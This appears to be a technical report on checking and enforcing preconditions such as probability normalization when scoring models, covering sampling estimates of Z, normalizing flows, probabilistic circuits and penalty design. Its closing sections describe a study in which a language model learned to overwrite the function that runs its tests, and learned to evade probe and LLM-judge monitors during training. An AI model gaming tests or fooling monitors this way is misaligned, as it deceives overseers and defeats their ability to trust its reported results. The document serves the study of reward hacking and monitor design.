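| Case | Precondition | Who or what can break it | Is one output enough to check? | Best known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability forecasts | The entries sum to one | The forecaster | Yes | Divide by the sum, or use a score that penalizes excess mass |
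| Text compression | Probabilities sum to one and use only earlier text | The entry's code | For the sum, yes; for the use of later text, no | Decode the compressed file |
| Statistical programs | Z over all data sets is one | The model that writes the program | Yes, if anyone can compute Z | A restricted language such as SafeStan |
| Energy-based models | Z is correct, and training samples follow the model | The network or the sampler | No | A model whose structure fixes Z |
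| Importance weights and KL penalties | The policy doesn't depend on the records, and samples come from the stated distribution | Training or generator settings | No | Fresh records, and logs of the actual sampling probabilities |
| Confidence reports | The model doesn't fail on purpose | The model | No | A non-hackable reward |
| Forecasts of events people can influence | The forecast doesn't affect the event | Readers who react | No | Score only unread forecasts |
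| Proofs | The kernel accepted the stated theorem without new axioms | The prover or a software flaw | Yes | A fixed statement, an axiom audit and a second kernel pass |

Normalization and typing are properties of the output, so a program can check them directly, given enough computing time. Checking conditions on a process requires records or controls, such as collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

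Other conditions concern a set of outputs. A single answer of "unknown" with confidence 0 may be honest, so to find out whether a model is giving up on questions it could answer, a developer has to compare its accuracy over many questions with that of a model trained only for correctness.

Detecting a causal effect requires an experiment, which can be very large. In the fuel example, publishing a forecast of 32.5% lowered the chance of a shortage from 40% to 37.75%. An experimenter could publish the forecast on randomly chosen weekends and withhold it on others. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the experiment would need about 7,400 weekends of each kind, which would take about 280 years in one town.

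### Checking every outcome or a sample

The most reliable way to find Z is to evaluate the report at every possible outcome and add up the results. Three coin flips have 2³ = 8 possible outcomes, and 30 flips have 2³⁰, or about a billion. If each evaluation takes one second, checking three flips takes eight seconds and checking 30 takes about 34 years.

A program that treats all flips alike gives the same probability to every data set with the same number of heads, so 31 evaluations, one for each possible number of heads, would be enough for 30 flips. But a policy could write a program that adds a bonus for one particular order, and this shortcut would probably miss it.

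Random sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose a report gives each of 10,000 outcomes a probability of 0.0001, then adds 1 to one of them, so the total Z is 2. A checker who draws 1,000 outcomes uniformly has a 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, chance of missing the inflated one, in which case she estimates Z as 1. If she draws it once, she estimates Z as 11. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 draws, three times as many evaluations as checking every outcome. *Better Sum Estimation via Weighted Sampling* (Beretta and Tětek, 2021) notes that uniform sampling gives no useful guarantee unless the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

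Drawing outcomes in proportion to their reported values gives a much better estimate of Z, the sum of those values. The inflated outcome then makes up about half of the draws. If an outcome with reported value w appears in a fraction f of the draws, Z is about w/f, here 1/0.5 = 2. With 400 draws, the typical error is about 5%.

Bhattacharya, Mondal and Pradhan (2026) use this idea in *Almost Instance Optimal Sum and Moment Estimation Using Weighted Sampling* and show that the number of draws depends on how concentrated the mass is. Beretta and Tětek prove that in the worst case, when all n outcomes have equal values, keeping the error within a fraction ε requires about √n/ε draws, up to a constant factor. For 30 coin flips and a 5% error, that is about 655,000 draws instead of a billion evaluations.

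This method requires a sampler that draws outcomes in proportion to the report, which is hard to build for energy-based models. If the sampler never reaches a region with large mass, it draws the other outcomes too often and the estimate of Z is too low.

### Scores that should be impossible

A positive log score on discrete data proves that some "probability" was above one. Checking for a positive score needs no extra computation and gives no false positives if the score is exact, but it misses any violation that keeps each reported value at or below one, as the contest's caches did.

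Densities don't have this alarm because their numerical values depend on the unit of measurement. A density of 5 per meter is the same as 0.005 per millimeter, but the log score is 1.61 in the first case and −5.30 in the second, so a log score of zero has no special meaning.

Adding uniform noise to rounded data makes it possible again to detect when Z is above one. If values are one unit apart and the noise covers that whole unit, the bound in *Flow++* implies that Z is above one whenever the average log-density is above zero.

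If the designers simulated the data, they know the true distribution h and can compare a report's log score with the score h gets. For any normalized report q chosen before the data, the average of q(y)/h(y) is at most one, so the chance that q outscores h by more than b nats is at most e^(−b). For five nats, that is below 1%. Units cancel in the ratio, so the test also works for densities. Designers who test 10,000 candidates can keep the total chance of a false alarm to about 1% by raising the threshold to 13.8 nats.

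Comparing a model's score with that of the true distribution can also expose a bad scoring method. Theis and colleagues examined Parzen window estimates, which place a small bell curve on each image a model generates and score test images under the resulting density. On handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, while a simple model that groups similar images scored 313. No valid log score could rank the simple model above the true distribution on average, so the estimates had to be at fault.

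Inspecting generated samples does not replace checking the score. Theis and colleagues point out that a mixture of 1% of a good image model and 99% noise produces almost only noise, yet its log score is at most 4.61 nats below the good model's.

### Small tolerances in long texts

Numerical checks need some tolerance because computers round numbers and sampling adds random error. In the coin experiments, Karwowski and colleagues allowed log Z to differ from zero by 0.05 for a whole data set. Allowing the same difference for every token of a text would be far looser because the tokens' log scores add up, so a policy could gain 50 nats over 1,000 tokens and still pass every check.

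Accidental errors do much less harm because they partly cancel. If each token's error is randomly +0.05 or −0.05, the total over 1,000 tokens is typically about 1.6 nats. But training reinforces errors that raise the score, so they can all end up with the same sign.

In the text-compression contest, a gain of 0.05 nats per token would have improved a score by about 0.03 bits per byte, and entries competed over thousandths of a bit. To keep the total gain over 1,000 tokens below 0.05 nats, a checker can allow only 0.00005 nats per token. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can round a number by up to 0.4%, so the check needs more precise arithmetic.

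### What each kind of enforcement leaves open

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | What an optimizer can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Every output meets the condition, apart from numerical errors | Some useful outputs become impossible or very large | Rounding, and conditions the construction doesn't cover |
| Dividing by Z | The result is normalized if Z is exact | Evaluating all outcomes | Errors in an estimated Z |
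| Penalty | With the right formula, the best output meets the condition | Measuring the violation in training | Violations that earn more than they cost |
| Gate | No rewarded output fails the check | Rejecting some valid outputs | Anything the check misses |
| Different score | Breaking the condition no longer pays | Extra computation, or blindness to some real errors | Errors the new score ignores |

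Ordinary language models combine the first two methods. Their last step, softmax, turns arbitrary numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This guarantees that the probabilities sum to 1, but it requires a number for every word in the vocabulary.

A model needs less computation if it first assigns a probability to each class of words and then to each word in the chosen class. With 10,000 words in 100 equal classes, it needs 200 numbers instead of 10,000 to score a word, and the products of the class and word probabilities still sum to one. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (Chen, Grangier and Auli, 2015) compared the two methods using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.

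| Vocabulary | Training time | Softmax | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | One day | 123.8 | 138.2 |
| 793,000 words | One week | 108.3 | 85.2 |

The two-step method lost on the small vocabulary but won on the large one, where its speed let it train on many more examples.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow handles continuous data by reshaping a simple distribution, such as a standard normal. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, review the method. An invertible function f maps each data point x to a point in the simple distribution, which has density n. The density of x is then

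q(x) = n(f(x)) · |det f′(x)|

The second factor, the Jacobian determinant, measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. In one dimension, it is the slope of f. For example, f(x) = x/10 maps a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 to the standard normal, and its slope is 1/10. Z would be 10 without this factor, but is one with it, because changing variables from x to f(x) turns the integral of q into the integral of n, which is one.

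Computing a general determinant for d variables takes time proportional to d³, so designers usually choose layers whose determinant is easy to compute. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes this as giving up unrestricted architecture in exchange for tractable likelihood and sampling. *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models* (Kong, 2020) shows that some basic flows of moderate depth may represent only a limited range of distributions in higher dimensions. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) notes that other classes of flows can approximate any density.

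In *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows*, Assheton (2026) leaves the network unrestricted and instead penalizes zero or negative determinants. This makes f invertible near each point but not necessarily overall. Assheton acknowledges that a flow could wrap around a circle and cover the same points again.

Suppose f keeps each point's distance from the origin of a plane but doubles its angle. It stretches area by a factor of two everywhere except at the origin, so the penalty detects almost no violation. The standard normal density depends only on distance, so q is exactly twice that density, Z is 2, and the policy gains 0.69 nats.

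A mathematically invertible flow can lose that property when run on a computer. If ten layers each multiply a number by 0.1 and add a constant, differences between inputs shrink by a factor of ten billion. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so different inputs can round to the same output.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) ran images forwards and then backwards through Glow, a flow trained on small photographs. Glow reconstructed photographs from the same collection almost perfectly, but 37% of texture images and all random-noise images produced infinite errors, so their computed likelihoods were meaningless. Residual Flow, another design, never produced an infinite error, although its reconstructions of ordinary photographs were less exact. The problem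 was not obvious during training, but it can be checked for by running an output forwards and then backwards, which takes little computation.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit builds a large distribution from small ones using weighted sums and products. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, proves that Z is one if the circuit meets four conditions:

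1. The small distributions are normalized.
2. The inputs to each product have no variables in common.
3. The inputs to each sum cover the same variables.
4. The weights in each sum are non-negative and add up to one.

Multiplying the distributions of two different coins gives a valid joint distribution, but multiplying a fair coin's distribution by itself gives heads and tails 0.25 each, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1. Karwowski and colleagues note that these conditions resemble the rules of their safe language, which requires a program to observe each data point exactly once.

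Circuits also make Z easy to compute when the weights do not add up to one. A checker replaces each small distribution with its total mass and evaluates the circuit once. A circuit for 30 flips that mixes two kinds of coin has 60 small distributions, so one pass through them replaces a billion evaluations. Peharz describes a procedure that then adjusts the weights so that Z = 1, without changing the distribution or the circuit's structure. A circuit required to have normalized weights can therefore still represent all the same distributions.

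Circuits that meet the restrictions on sums and products can represent any distribution, but some distributions that other models describe compactly need exponentially large circuits. The restrictions make calculations easy that are intractable in general. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland and Choi, 2025) explains that summing out variables is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, but takes time proportional to the circuit's size when the circuit meets these restrictions.

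*SymCircuit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find good circuit structures, with weights that always sum to one. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) combines circuits with language models to predict several bytes of text at once, and normalizes the circuits' weights with a softmax.

Neither flows nor circuits enforce conditions on the process, and neither prevents narrow spikes on rounded values.

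### Repairs, gates and replacement scores

Dividing by Z preserves the policy's relative scores and works with any architecture. But the program has to divide by the correct value, which Idan3011's (2026) entry in the compression contest did not do. When Z is an estimate, the optimizer can gain by putting mass where the estimator rarely samples.

A gate needs a rule for outputs it cannot check. When Karwowski and colleagues used SafeStan's conditions as a gate, a PyMC program that failed to translate into Stan kept its reward. Every program that ran also translated, so none of them avoided the check in that experiment. But with longer training, a policy could learn to write programs that the translator can't handle. Rejecting such programs would prevent this but would also penalize unusual valid ones.

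Replacing the score removes the incentive to violate the precondition, whereas checking the output only catches violations, but each replacement has its own preconditions or fails to detect some errors. For example, multiplying the predicted density by a constant doesn't change Hyvärinen's score, but the score also fails to detect when probability is divided wrongly between two separate groups of outcomes.

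### When a penalty is too weak

The plain log score rises by one nat for every unit increase in log Z, so a penalty has to cancel exactly that gain. The table shows the best total mass for a policy that can choose its scale freely.

| Penalty subtracted from the log score | Best value of log Z |
|---|---|
| 0.9 × log Z | As large as possible |
| 1 × log Z | Any value, since scale has no effect |
| 1.1 × log Z | As small as possible |
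| 0.1 × (log Z)² | 5 |
| 1 × (log Z)² | 0.5 |
| 10 × (log Z)² | 0.05 |
| Z − 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues studied both the plain and the squared log Z penalty. They point out that the plain penalty with weight 1 gives the ordinary log-likelihood. The squared penalty never fully removes the gain from increasing log Z, because near log Z = 0 the penalty is much smaller than the gain. With weight α, the penalized reward is highest at log Z = 1/(2α).

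In *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models*, Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) prove limits on how much accuracy a model loses when a training penalty pushes log Z towards zero. They also construct inputs for which Z varies widely, so the penalty works better on some inputs than on others.

To save time, Chen and colleagues calculate Z for only a random sample of the training examples and increase the penalty to match. If they check one example in ten, the penalty is ten times as large, so its average stays the same. This works only if the policy can't predict which examples the program will check.

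A penalty for detected violations deters them only if the detector catches enough of them. In the coin experiments, the reward was capped at 20 nats and an honest program averaged about −2 at best. Suppose a violation scores 20 nats if it goes undetected and −100 if it is caught. If the detector catches one violation in ten, a violation still averages 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 nats. An honest program scores higher on average only if the detection rate is above about 18%. Without the cap, no fixed penalty is large enough, because a policy can make Z so large that the reward from undetected violations outweighs the penalty.

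### Training against a detector

These calculations assume that the detection rate stays the same during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what happens when the policy can adapt. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests instead of solving the problem.

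One kind of real detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a larger language model that judged the code. The simulated detectors returned the correct labels with a random share of them reversed.

Most runs still learned to cheat when a real detector imposed the penalty. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. The simulated detectors made random errors, which gave the policy no pattern to learn. With the 90% detector, a cheating answer earned 3.5 points but lost 3 points nine times out of ten, so it averaged 0.8, while an honest attempt averaged about 1.25.

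Real detectors make errors that follow patterns. Without a detector, 5% of cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% with the judge. The share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were more common when the judge was wrong, but their correlations with the judge being right were only about −0.03, so neither explains much of the judge's failure.

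Adding a second judge may not help much. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%.

Penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer did not stop the cheating. Penalties worth twice that reward, and proportional to the probe's score, stopped more of it, but in 40% of those runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless.

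Wong and colleagues also tried discarding flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. Discarding answers flagged by the probe stopped the policy from learning to disguise its internal activations, but the policy still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Discarding answers flagged by the judge had no benefit.

An exact check of a mathematical precondition is harder for a policy to fool than a learned detector. Comments in a program's code can't change the sum of the probabilities it assigns, and a persuasive explanation can't make Lean's kernel accept a false step. A policy can still exploit the check's tolerance or the software around it. Learned detectors are more useful where no exact check exists, such as detecting when a model starts giving up on hard questions.

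Better detectors helped in two further tasks. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, flagged more answers and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In a medical chat task, these changes reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses to the level reached by training without the faulty reward, without lowering performance. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge fully suppressed invented facts, but the improved probe reduced them by only 9%. The probe had detected 68% of the bad answers in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned to invent facts.
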